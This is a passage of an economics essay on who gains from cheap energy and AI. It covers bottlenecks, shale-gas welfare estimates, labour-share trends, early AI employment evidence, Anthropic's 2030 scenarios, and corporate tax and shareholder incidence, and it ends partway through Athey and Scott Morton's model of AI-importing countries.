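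David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, showed in general how the effects of large changes depart from Hulten's rule. The direction of the departure depends on whether an input's share of spending rises or falls as it gets cheaper. When the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5 and the price of energy halves, energy's share falls from 6 to 4.3 per cent, so the next improvement is worth less. When σ is above 1, the share rises and further improvements are worth more.

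Price increases have the opposite effect. In the 6 per cent example, doubling the price of energy lowers output by 4.8 per cent, while halving it raises output by only 3.6 per cent. Baqaee and Farhi's estimate of the damage from the oil shocks of the 1970s roughly triples when they allow for this effect. An oil crisis is therefore a poor guide to how much an economy would gain from very cheap oil.

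### Who gained from cheaper gas, and who might from solar power

The American shale boom made natural gas much cheaper. From 2007 to 2013, new drilling methods raised US natural gas production by more than 25 per cent. Hausman and Kellogg (2015), in *Welfare and Distributional Implications of Shale Gas*, estimated how supply and demand respond to price, and used the results to calculate what gas would have cost in 2013 without the boom. They found that the boom had lowered the price by $3.45 per thousand cubic feet, about half the average price in the previous decade.

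| Group | Gain or loss per year |
|---|---|
| Buyers of gas | +$74 billion |
| Owners of existing wells | −$30 billion |
| Owners of new wells | +$4 billion |
| Total | +$48 billion |

The total gain is about a third of one per cent of GDP, or $150 per person, before subtracting any environmental damage. Hulten's theorem implies a gain of about this size, because Americans spent only about 1 per cent of GDP on gas. The owners of existing wells lost $30 billion, so two-fifths of the buyers' gain came at their expense.

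Households and businesses that bought gas received the whole fall in the wholesale price. Buyers of products made with gas gained less. The world market sets the price of American fertiliser, and that price did not fall much, so American fertiliser makers kept the saving and expanded. Hausman and Kellogg found the same for a common plastic. These manufacturers captured a rent even though they had not invented anything and did not dominate their market.

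Solar power could bring a larger gain. Arkolakis and Walsh project that solar panels with enough batteries to supply power around the clock will fall in cost from $2,145 to $570 per kilowatt by 2040. Wholesale electricity prices would then fall by 20 to 80 per cent, with the largest falls in sunny places. They estimate the effect on wages from how much each industry spends on electricity compared with labour. Aluminium smelters spend almost as much on electricity as on labour, while law firms spend hardly anything on electricity.

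The average real wage rises by 1.8 per cent directly, and by 2.6 per cent once higher incomes have increased demand for other products. These gains are worthwhile but amount to only about a year or two of normal wage growth. The estimates may be too high, because they assume that retail prices fall by the same percentage as wholesale prices, which Arkolakis and Walsh consider unlikely. Generation accounts for 62 per cent of the retail price. If only that part became cheaper, the direct gain would be closer to 1.1 per cent.

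Solar power itself shows how new bottlenecks appear. Panels and batteries are manufactured goods whose prices have fallen very fast, but the land, construction work and permits for a solar farm have not become cheaper in the same way. On these projections, land, construction and permits will make up more than half the cost of a new installation by 2040, so even free panels and batteries would cut the cost by less than half.

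### New uses for cheap energy

Optimists reply that such calculations assume that the range of products stays the same. In *Energy Superabundance*, Vernon and Dourado (2022) argue that the main benefit of cheap energy is that it makes new goods and services affordable. They imagine large-scale desalination, indoor farming, and flights from New York to Sydney in under an hour. People in very different societies seem to spend a little over an hour a day travelling, so faster transport would let them reach more jobs and places in the same time.

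Vernon and Dourado define superabundance as 40 kilowatts of continuous energy use per person, more than four times the US level. They cite an estimate that demand for energy rises by about 0.57 per cent when its price falls by 1 per cent. If demand kept responding this way, the price would have to fall by about 92 per cent before Americans used 40 kilowatts each. Buyers would gain about 1.6 times what they now spend on energy, or about 6 per cent of GDP if that spending is 3.8 per cent of GDP. This is again a modest gain for such a large change.

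But an estimate based on past behaviour cannot include uses that nobody has invented yet. Demand for lighting and transport in nineteenth-century Britain responded to price much more strongly than it does now, according to a study by Roger Fouquet that Vernon and Dourado cite. Multiplying coal's share of manufacturing costs by the percentage of coal saved would also have left out most of the electric motor's benefit.

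Arkolakis and Walsh give another reason the long-run gain could be larger. Since the 1970s, companies and researchers have put great effort into using less energy. If energy stopped being scarce, they could work on other problems, and overall growth would speed up. Hulten's theorem leaves out this effect because it does not model where new techniques come from.

But many of the new uses are also limited by things other than the price of energy. Vernon and Dourado complain that long security queues, slow boarding and sprawling airports have made flying inconvenient, and cheaper fuel would fix none of these. In Kenya, newly connected households used little power because they could afford few appliances. The optimistic argument is strongest for products that are too expensive because of the energy they need, which may include desalinated water, and it weakens as energy's share of the cost falls.

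### How much work AI can make cheaper

Intelligence has a much larger share of costs than energy does, so cheap intelligence should matter more. The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which applies Hulten's theorem to the tasks that make up people's jobs. He multiplied four numbers:

- AI could affect about 20 per cent of work, weighted by pay.
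- Businesses would find it profitable to use AI for about 23 per cent of that work within ten years, which leaves 4.6 per cent of all work.
- AI would save about 27 per cent of the labour cost of these tasks.
- Labour makes up a little over half of the total cost, so the overall saving on each task is about 15 per cent.

Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 15 per cent gives a gain in productivity of about 0.7 per cent over ten years.

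The method is sound for small changes, but the forecast depends heavily on what AI can do, and all the inputs date from an early stage of the technology. The 27 per cent came from experiments with the writing and customer-service tools of 2023, and the 23 per cent from a study of computer vision. In 2023, AI models could help with an email or a short piece of code. By late 2026 they often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. As an illustration, if AI could affect half of all work, were profitable to use for four-fifths of that, and halved labour costs there, the same multiplication would give 11 per cent instead of 0.7.

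The economic data are not yet conclusive. The small effect on productivity so far fits Acemoglu's forecast, but the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected a gain within three years that is twice what he forecast for ten years. His estimate leaves out scientific discoveries made with AI, which he did not expect to matter much within a decade.

### Weak links

Even if AI does a large part of the work, the remaining tasks may limit the overall gain. The economist Charles Jones calls these tasks weak links. For example, a company that designs a medicine in a day still needs years to test it on patients, and a builder with perfect drawings still needs bricks, workers and planning permission.

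Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, measured how automation had contributed to past US growth and used the results to project its future effect. In their model, machines gradually take over tasks in research as well as in production. Growth speeds up, but output is only about 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and about 19 per cent higher by 2060. The gains come slowly because people still perform some essential tasks, and they improve at these much more slowly than machines improve at theirs. The projection relies on the historical pace of automation, so the gains would arrive sooner if AI took over tasks faster than earlier machines did.

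Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in their third thesis that the scarce inputs in most organisations are the authority to make decisions, the organisation's own data, the redesign of work and the political skill to overcome resistance, rather than intelligence. They give the example of a tax authority looking for fraud. An AI model can already compare declarations and pick out suspicious ones, but officials must legally justify every decision against a taxpayer and defend it on appeal. A better model would find a few more suspicious cases but would not speed up the appeals.

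Medical records are a second example. Starting in 2009, the US government spent $27 billion to help hospitals replace paper records with digital ones. More than ten years later, doctors were spending about half their day on the digital records and about a quarter with patients.

This example can also support the opposite conclusion. Doctors spend so long on records partly because the software cannot listen to a consultation and write the notes. A more intelligent system could, which would free some of those hours for patients. The high prices that some customers pay for the best models are also hard to reconcile with the thesis. Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept that AI is very useful for coding, but note that coding is a small part of the economy.

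### Removing one bottleneck after another

Unlike electricity, AI may also supply some of the inputs that are now scarce. A model that plans projects, runs experiments or controls a robot does work that would otherwise be a bottleneck. Under the formula, if AI eliminates a share *s* of all costs and σ is 0.5, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*)².

That result assumes that the people and machines replaced by AI move to the remaining work and are just as useful there. If none of them can move, output grows only by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*).

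| Share of original costs that becomes free | Output if everyone moves to the remaining work | Output if nobody can move |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 25 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 10 times |

In the table, automating the first 30 per cent of costs doubles output, while going from 80 to 90 per cent quadruples it. A modest effect in the early years could therefore precede an enormous one, but it is equally consistent with a bottleneck that never goes away. Retraining matters because, when 30 per cent of costs are automated, more than half of the possible gain depends on displaced people finding equally productive work elsewhere.

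AI's progress during 2026 gives some idea of which bottlenecks will disappear first. By late in the year, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Both fields have few weak links. A proof, for example, needs no laboratory or building permit, and a computer can check every step. Rapid progress in mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI can do very difficult thinking, but weaker evidence about how quickly it could improve housing or health care.

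Research matters more than its share of costs implies, because it can make other inputs cheaper too. If AI makes 30 per cent of costs free, and discoveries made with its help cut the cost of everything else by a fifth, output is multiplied by 2.55, compared with 2.04 without the discoveries. A better battery or a faster way to build houses would have this kind of effect. Some discoveries will take time to confirm. For example, nobody can learn a drug's ten-year effects in one year unless simulations become good enough to replace the trial.

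Much of the work of reorganising a business is cognitive, such as mapping procedures, cleaning up data or writing instructions, and AI agents can already do some of it. But an AI system that proposes a better way to run the tax authority has no power to impose it. Elected politicians could give AI that power or reserve it for people, and they might have good reasons to reserve it for people even if that made the tax authority slower.

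AI has been slower to take on physical work. General-purpose AI models can now control robots, though less reliably than they write software, and every robot needs metal, motors and a factory to build it. If robots learn to build other robots, this bottleneck should ease as well. Land and raw materials would still be scarce, and some processes would still take time.

For these reasons, AI will probably not always have as little effect as cheap energy. But output is also unlikely to rise as fast as AI's abilities, because it is limited by whichever necessary input grows most slowly.

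### Who gains when a bottleneck remains

If one input becomes abundant and another stays scarce, the owners of the scarce one can charge more for it. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 30 goes to the suppliers of cognitive work and 70 to the owners of all other inputs. AI then doubles the amount of cognitive work while the other inputs stay fixed. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5 and markets are competitive, the income divides as follows.

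| | Before | After AI doubles cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of cognitive work, human and AI | 30 | 21 |
| Owners of the scarce inputs | 70 | 97 |
| Total output | 100 | 118 |

Output rises by 18, but the owners of the scarce inputs gain 27. The extra 9 comes out of the earnings of people who supply cognitive work. They supply twice as much as before and earn about a third as much per unit. Competition among AI companies would not prevent this, because the rent goes to the owners of the scarce inputs.

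Benzell and Brynjolfsson (2019), in *Digital Abundance and Scarce Genius*, build a model of this kind with three inputs: ordinary labour, ordinary capital and what they call genius. Digital technology can copy the first two cheaply, in the form of software and robots, but not the third. Genius mainly means exceptional people who can tell which ideas are worth pursuing or can run a large business well. It also covers what they call virtual real estate, such as a patent or a social network that everybody already uses.

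While genius is plentiful, the economy behaves as if it had only labour and capital. As these become abundant, genius becomes the bottleneck and receives a growing share of income. Technology that makes ordinary labour or capital more productive can then lower both wages and interest rates. The two economists wanted to explain why workers' pay had stagnated and real interest rates had fallen for decades while computers improved rapidly. In most models of automation, by contrast, interest rates rise at least for a time because firms compete for money to invest in new machines.

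The model usefully explains how rents can move to a scarce input, but two of its premises are dated. Falling interest rates were part of the puzzle in 2019, whereas Krugman now complains that the AI boom is pushing them up. Benzell and Brynjolfsson also assumed that computers were poor at creative work and at solving large problems, but AI's results in mathematics show that at least some kinds of exceptional talent can be copied. If that continues, rents should move from rare talent towards things that are harder to copy, such as well-located land.

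Housing is the most familiar example. Suppose a town has 1,000 rented homes, each let for 1,500 a month, and the council allows no new building. Local firms adopt AI, become more productive and raise everyone's pay by 500 a month. People elsewhere, whose pay has not changed, now want to move in. They bid rents up to 2,000, at which point living in the town is no better than living anywhere else. All of the tenants' extra pay goes to their landlords, who together collect another 500,000 a month. Residents who own their homes keep the gain, but only because they own scarce land.

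If the council instead gives permits freely and builders can supply new homes at a rent of 1,600, rents can rise by only 100, and tenants keep 400 of the 500. The technology and the wages are the same in both cases. AI might lower the builders' costs further, by designing homes or operating machinery, but this would help tenants only if builders could get permission to build.

Scarcity lasts longer for some inputs than for others. New factories can relieve a shortage of AI chips. Permits are scarce only because a government limits their number, so a rule change can quickly remove the rent, at the expense of existing holders. The supply of land in a city center is fixed, but taller buildings and faster transport can provide more homes within reach of it. Where supply cannot expand, the public receives a share of the rent only by owning the scarce input or taxing its owners.

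## What the public gains or loses as workers

Most households own little land and few shares, and live mainly on what they earn from work. A technology that lowers prices can still leave them worse off if it lowers their pay by a larger percentage. Suppose a bookkeeper earns 3,000 a month and spends all of it. If AI lowers prices by 5 per cent, her pay buys what 3,158 would have bought before. If AI also cuts her pay to 2,400, she can buy only what 2,526 would have bought before, which leaves her 16 per cent worse off.

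The real wage, which is pay adjusted for the prices of what workers buy, combines the two effects.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do. A new technology then affects the demand for labour in three ways:

- *Displacement.* Machines take over tasks that people used to do, which lowers the labour share.
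- *Productivity.* Cheaper production raises output and incomes, so demand grows for the tasks that people still do.
- *Reinstatement.* New tasks appear in which people have an advantage, which raises both the demand for labour and the labour share.

At an insurer, for example, AI might read claims that clerks used to read. If premiums fall, the insurer may sell more policies and need more sales staff. It may also hire people to check the AI's decisions, a job that did not exist before.

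Whether workers gain or lose depends heavily on how much money the machine saves, and a machine that saves little can be worse for them than one that saves a lot. Suppose people do a task for 100 in wages. A machine that does it for 95 eliminates all those wages but saves customers only 5. A machine that does it for 20 eliminates the same wages but leaves customers with 80 to spend on other things, and that spending creates work elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies that displace workers while saving little "so-so".

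For the economy as a whole, the average wage is output per worker multiplied by the labour share. If output per worker is 100 and the labour share is 60 per cent, the average wage is 60. If automation raises output per worker to 110 but cuts the labour share to 50 per cent, the average wage falls to 55. If output per worker rises to 130 with the labour share at 50 per cent, the average wage rises to 65. The average wage falls whenever the labour share falls by a larger proportion than output per worker grows.

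The supply of machines affects this too. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, give a rule for small changes in a competitive economy:

labour share × growth in wages + capital share × growth in the cost of using capital ≈ growth in productivity.

Suppose labour receives 60 per cent of income, capital receives 40 per cent and productivity rises by 3 per cent. If firms can get all the machines they want at the old cost, wages rise by 5 per cent. But if machines are scarce and the cost of using them rises by 7.5 per cent, their owners receive the whole gain and wages do not rise. If that cost rises by more than 7.5 per cent, wages fall.

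Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data to estimate the three effects in the United States. They attribute slower employment growth in the three decades before their study to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and to weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

### Wages in the British industrial revolution

A shortage of capital also caused the best-known case of wages lagging behind output, according to the economic historian Robert Allen. In *Engels’ pause*, Allen (2009) named the case after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845.

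| Period in Britain | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

By Allen's figures, labour's share of income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth, while the return on capital rose from about 10 per cent to more than 20 per cent. Real wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830.

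Allen argues that the new inventions created more demand for factories and machines than Britain could quickly meet. In his model only people with property save, so capital could grow only as fast as they reinvested their profits. Capital earned high returns and wages stagnated until supply caught up with demand around the middle of the nineteenth century, after which wages rose in line with productivity. The high profits made Britain more unequal but also paid for the investment that ended the wage stagnation.

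Other historians blame war, bad harvests and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen suspects these were incidental, because his model reproduces the pattern without them. But his model could fit the past well and still leave out something that mattered.

The figures are also disputed. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) recalculates the growth in output per worker between 1780 and 1840 as 39 per cent. For real wages over the same period, Allen's own index of living costs gives a rise of 18 per cent instead of 12. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate 35 per cent and Gregory Clark 46.5 per cent, which would mean there was no pause in wage growth. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer these two higher estimates.

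He objects more strongly to how Allen calculated the labour share. Allen had to adjust wages for the prices of what workers bought, because nobody then had a good index for the prices of what they produced. Suppose a weaver earns 10 for making cloth that sells for 20, so labour's share is half. He then learns to make twice as much, but the price of cloth halves. His cloth still sells for 20 and he still earns 10, so labour's share is still half. But if the price of bread hasn't changed, he can buy no more of it than before.

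With the newer price data, Crafts finds that labour's share of income rose slightly, from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 60.2 per cent in 1860. Allen's figures show a fall to 44.4 per cent. Profits' share grew in Crafts's figures too, but at the expense of landowners.

Foreign customers probably received much of the gain from cheap British cloth. Between 1801 and 1840, the price of Britain's exports fell by 44 per cent relative to the price of its imports. The population was also growing unusually fast. Crafts estimates that in earlier times this growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter, so even a small rise in wages was a good result.

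Britain's experience is reasonable evidence that workers can wait decades for a new technology to improve their living standards, but much weaker evidence that employers took workers' share of income.

### The labour share since 1980

Conversable Economist (2019) compares the pause with recent decades in the United States, when technology advanced quickly, typical wages stagnated and profits rose sharply. Korinek and colleagues cite an estimate that the US labour share fell by just over four percentage points in the four decades after 1980.

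A fall in the labour share from 64 to 60 per cent has a limited effect on the average wage. If output per worker doubles over the same period, the average wage rises by 87.5 per cent instead of 100 per cent. A typical worker's wage can rise by much less, because the labour share also includes the pay of chief executives and star engineers.

David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, link the decline in the labour share to large firms. The most successful firms usually pay a smaller fraction of the value they produce as wages than other firms do. Suppose a superstar firm pays 40 per cent and its smaller rivals pay 70 per cent. If the superstar and its rivals each produce half of an industry's value, the industry's labour share is 55 per cent. If the superstar grows to 70 per cent of the industry, the labour share falls to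 49 per cent, even though no firm has changed the fraction it pays.

Autor and colleagues found that the labour share fell most in industries where sales became more concentrated. Most of the fall came from the growth of firms with low labour shares, while the typical firm's share changed much less. The public may still have gained if the growing firms won customers with lower prices or better products. But a firm can also have a low labour share because it charges far more than its costs.

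Part of the decline in labor's share of income may come from how statisticians measure it. A shopkeeper's income is partly pay for her work and partly profit on her shop, and statisticians have to guess the split. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin concluded in 2013 that the method used to estimate this split accounted for about a third of the fall in the published US labor share.

The treatment of research and software affects the measured labour share even more. Suppose a firm produces goods worth 200 and pays 120 in wages, including 20 to programmers who write software for its own use. If statisticians count the software as an ordinary expense, the labour share is 60 per cent. If they count it as an investment, they add 20 to the firm's output, and the labour share falls to 54.5 per cent although nobody's pay has changed. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng argued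 in 2020 that this accounting change explains the entire decline in the US labour share.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that the share of income going to capital is still rising. The rise began long before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about AI's effects.

### Jobs and pay since ChatGPT

In controlled trials, AI has helped inexperienced workers most. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) describes a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 per cent on average and by about 30 per cent among the less skilled and experienced. This could raise novices' pay by making them more valuable, or let employers manage with fewer of them.

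The most detailed study of actual pay comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI seemed likely to affect, including accountants, teachers and software developers. They linked the answers to official records and compared changes in earnings and hours between chatbot users and similar non-users. By December 2024 the average difference was close to zero, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2 per cent. The result was the same for daily users.

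Chatbots changed what people did at work. Where employers promoted them, about 17 per cent of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output or writing rules for its use, compared with about 8 per cent elsewhere. These new tasks are examples of reinstatement, though on a small scale. Most users spent the time they saved on other work.

American payroll records show a larger change, but only among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks 3.5 to 5 million employees of firms that use the payroll company ADP. In the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026. In other occupations, employment of that age group grew by about 10 per cent. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown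 at the same rate as in the others.

Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to AI. Employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it as an aid. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

The shortfall is large for the people it affects but small relative to total employment. In a similar ADP sample, people aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 per cent of jobs in November 2022. Even if all of them had worked in exposed occupations, a 19 per cent shortfall would amount to less than 2 per cent of all jobs.

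AI may not have caused the fall in junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, that the gap shrinks when they control for education, and that it is smaller in national surveys. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites a study in which Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler attribute the fall to remote work, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap after controlling for remote work and interest rates. Brookings reviewed the evidence and called it inconclusive, adding that it is premature to claim harm to particular groups.

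However, government records show a similar pattern. Lee Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that in the industries and states most exposed to AI, employment among workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared. Tucker estimates that changes in monetary policy may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not should help isolate its effect, but such studies disagree. Humlum and Vestergaard found a decline in young workers in occupations exposed to AI in Denmark, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. In the United States, Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at adopting firms. They identified these firms by their job advertisements, which may miss employers whose staff simply use a chatbot.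 The Danish comparison has a different weakness, because a firm that stops hiring juniors in expectation of using AI soon still counts as a firm without it.

In their review for the Federal Reserve, Carollo and colleagues judge that AI is having some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but that most of the transition is probably still to come. The decline in hiring is worth taking seriously, although its cause is uncertain. There is no sign yet that the average worker earns more because of AI. The Danish records end in 2024, before AI could do much of the work it can do now.

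### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues wrote their paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the subject. Forecasts of enormous change make its product look powerful, while evidence of little harm so far may make strict regulation less likely. People at the company have made both kinds of statement. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist and one of the paper's five authors, saw no significant effect on the US labour market yet.

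In *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic says it did the research because it is committed to making the transition good for society, including workers. It also published economic policy proposals in June 2026. Readers can check the model themselves, because the paper sets out every equation and an online version lets anyone change the assumptions.

The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, which include managers, professionals, and sales and office staff, make up 62 per cent of employment. AI does not directly affect the other occupations, such as electricians and construction workers. Displaced cognitive workers look for jobs in the other group, which takes time. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios.

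| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions* | | | |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of those tasks that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| *Results compared with no AI* | | | |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
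| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| *Levels* | | | |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

If GDP without AI were 100, labour would receive 60. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 132.4 and labour receives 45.2 per cent of it, which is still about 60. Capital income rises from 40 to about 73, so the whole gain goes to capital. The average wage of people who still have jobs is 9.7 per cent higher, but higher unemployment cancels the effect on total labour income.

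The return on capital can rise even under competition, as the return on other scarce inputs can. Every market for goods in the model is perfectly competitive, but demand for computers and other equipment still drives up the return on capital.

Not all of the extra capital income is rent, because some of it pays for the 56 per cent more capital that the economy has in this scenario. At the original rate of return, covering wear and tear on the additional capital and earning a normal profit on it would take about 22 of the extra 32 in GDP. The other 10 is a higher return on all capital, old and new.

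### A smaller share of a larger economy

The economist Alex Tabarrok finds the extreme scenario encouraging. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), he points out that labour income need not fall when the labour share does, because workers can receive a smaller share of a much larger economy. If the labour share falls from 60 to 45 per cent, GDP has to be a third larger to keep labour income unchanged. If it falls to 30 per cent, GDP has to double.

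The arithmetic is correct, but labour income stays level in the extreme scenario only because Korinek and colleagues assume that the stock of capital grows by 3 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in the cost of using it. They also ran the scenario with figures other than 3 per cent. The table multiplies their GDP result by their labour share to find total labour income in each case.

| Extra capital for each 1% rise in the cost of using it | GDP | Labour share | Total labour income |
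|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21% | 41% | −17% |
| 3% | +32% | 45% | About the same |
| No limit | +43% | 49% | +17% |

As in Allen's account of Britain, workers do better when the economy can build capital quickly. If that takes decades, they may be worse off the whole time. In the long run, additional machines should push the return on capital back down and let wages rise. But the model leaves out land, whose owners could keep part of the gain permanently.

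A less impressive AI could be worse for workers. In one variation, AI is no more widespread or productive than in the substantial scenario, but it does 90 per cent of its tasks alone, creates no new ones and arrives when capital is scarce. GDP rises by 7.2 per cent, while total labour income falls by about the same percentage. Compensating cognitive workers would take 84 per cent of the gain in GDP.

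There can also be large losses even when the total is unchanged. The table divides income in the extreme scenario among three groups, again with GDP without AI set at 100. The figures are rounded.

| Group | Income without AI | Income in the extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Workers from cognitive occupations | 37 | 26 |
| Workers in other occupations | 23 | 34 |
| Owners of capital | 40 | 73 |

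Total wages in cognitive occupations fall by 31 per cent, partly because pay falls and partly because people lose their jobs. The split depends on how quickly employers cut pay. If they cut it immediately, cognitive pay falls by 42 per cent but few people lose their jobs. If they cut it very slowly, pay stays close to its earlier level but 24 per cent of cognitive workers are unemployed.

Tabarrok accepts that the total hides such losses but thinks the scenario makes the adjustment look too hard. He argues that a retiring accountant does not need to retrain as a nurse, because a young person can choose nursing instead. But retirement could absorb a large fall in cognitive employment only if it were slow. If 2.5 per cent of cognitive workers retire each year and nobody replaces them, their number falls by about 10 per cent in four years and 22 per cent in ten. The extreme scenario cuts cognitive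 employment by 21.5 per cent in less than four years.

This kind of adjustment also shifts the burden onto young people. If employers keep their experienced staff and stop hiring, as the American payroll records suggest, people who have just trained for an occupation cannot enter it. Some will have spent years and borrowed money to qualify.

Tabarrok also ran the model over a ten-year period and found that workers as a group would need compensation only in the modest scenario. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, largely because they leave out robots. If robots improve quickly, they could take over many of the jobs that displaced office workers are supposed to move into.

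The model is optimistic in other ways too. In it, a displaced worker who finds a job in another occupation immediately earns the same as everyone else there, whereas a lawyer who becomes an electrician would probably start near the bottom of the pay range. As Fortune observes, the model also leaves out the possibility that people who lose their income will spend less, which could put others out of work.

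## What the public gains as shareholders, taxpayers and citizens

In Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030, all the gains from AI go to the owners of capital. Some of those owners are ordinary households, and governments can tax the others. How much profit returns to the public in these ways depends on who owns the shares, how much tax companies pay, and whether the profits end up in the country that uses the technology.

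### Where $100 of extra profit goes

US companies owe federal tax of 21 per cent on their profits, but most large ones pay much less. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a think tank that favours higher corporate taxes, tracks the tax that companies report. Its *Corporate Tax Avoidance* puts the rate for 706 profitable companies at 10.4 per cent in 2025, the lowest in more than 40 years of its studies. Alphabet paid 7.9 per cent, Meta 3.6, Microsoft 2.4 and Amazon 1.4.

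Profits left after tax belong to shareholders. Rosenthal and Mucciolo (2024) found that Americans' taxable accounts held 27 per cent of US stock in 2022, down from 79 per cent in 1965. Steven Rosenthal and Theo Burke earlier estimated that foreign investors held about 40 per cent in 2019. That leaves about a third for pension funds, other retirement accounts and tax-exempt bodies such as university endowments.

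The poorer half of Americans own few of these shares. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* puts their share at 1.1 per cent in early 2026. The Motley Fool, using the same data, reports that the richest 1 per cent hold half of all equities and the richest tenth hold 87 per cent. The Federal Reserve counts workplace pensions separately, and the table includes an assumption that the poorer half own 5 per cent of the stock in the pension and endowment group.

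| Who receives $100 of profit | Tax at 10.4% | Tax at 21% |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | $10 | $21 |
| Shareholders abroad | $36 | $32 |
| Americans' taxable accounts | $24 | $21 |
| Pension funds, retirement accounts and endowments | $30 | $26 |
| *Poorer half of Americans, as shareholders (included above)* | $1.70 | $1.50 |

The poorer half gain more from the tax than from the shares. If the government spent the $10 it collects equally on everyone, the poorer half would receive about $5, three times what they get as owners. If it collected the full 21 per cent, they would receive $10.50. Taxing dividends as well would add less than it once did, because so little stock is now in taxable accounts. A 20 per cent tax on the $24 in those accounts would raise only about $5.

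The rate of 10.4 per cent probably understates what companies will pay in the long run. York points out in *Here's Why Corporate Taxes May Appear Lower After the OBBBA* that a 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment and domestic research at once. Suppose a company earns 100 a year and buys servers for 60 that last six years. Its accountants spread the cost over those years, so it reports a profit of 90 every year. For tax purposes, it deducts all 60 in the first year and owes 21 per cent of the remaining 40, which is 9 per cent of its reported profit. In each of the next five years it has nothing left to deduct, so its tax is 23 per cent of reported profit. Over the six years, it pays the same total tax as if it had spread out the deductions.

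York, of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that supports the change, expects revenue to mostly recover by the end of the decade. But a company that buys more equipment every year, as AI companies now do, can keep postponing part of its tax. Some of the tax breaks are also permanent. By ITEP's figures, faster write-offs account for nearly three-quarters of the $18.7 billion that Microsoft avoided in 2025, but only about a sixth of Alphabet's $19.0 billion. Alphabet also benefited from tax breaks for research, foreign sales and pay in stock options.

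### Countries that import AI

A country that buys AI from foreign companies and owns no shares in them receives neither the tax nor the dividends. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, a 2025 paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research in the US, Athey and Scott Morton use a mathematical model to show how such a country could end up poorer than if AI had never arrived.

Their country has two sectors, neither of which exports. One hires both skilled and unskilled workers. The other consists of many firms that sell slightly different products, and AI can replace all of its unskilled workers. A foreign monopolist supplies the AI and charges each firm an access fee and a usage fee for every unit the firm produces.

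A firm adopts AI because it would otherwise lose customers to rivals that have it. It has no reason to consider that its former workers will crowd into the other sector and push down wages there, or that its fees will leave the country. Athey and Scott Morton combine the effects in one equation:

welfare with AI ÷ welfare without AI = (old unit cost ÷ new unit cost)^α × (*F* ÷ (*F* + φ))^(α/(σ−1)) × (income with AI ÷ income without AI).

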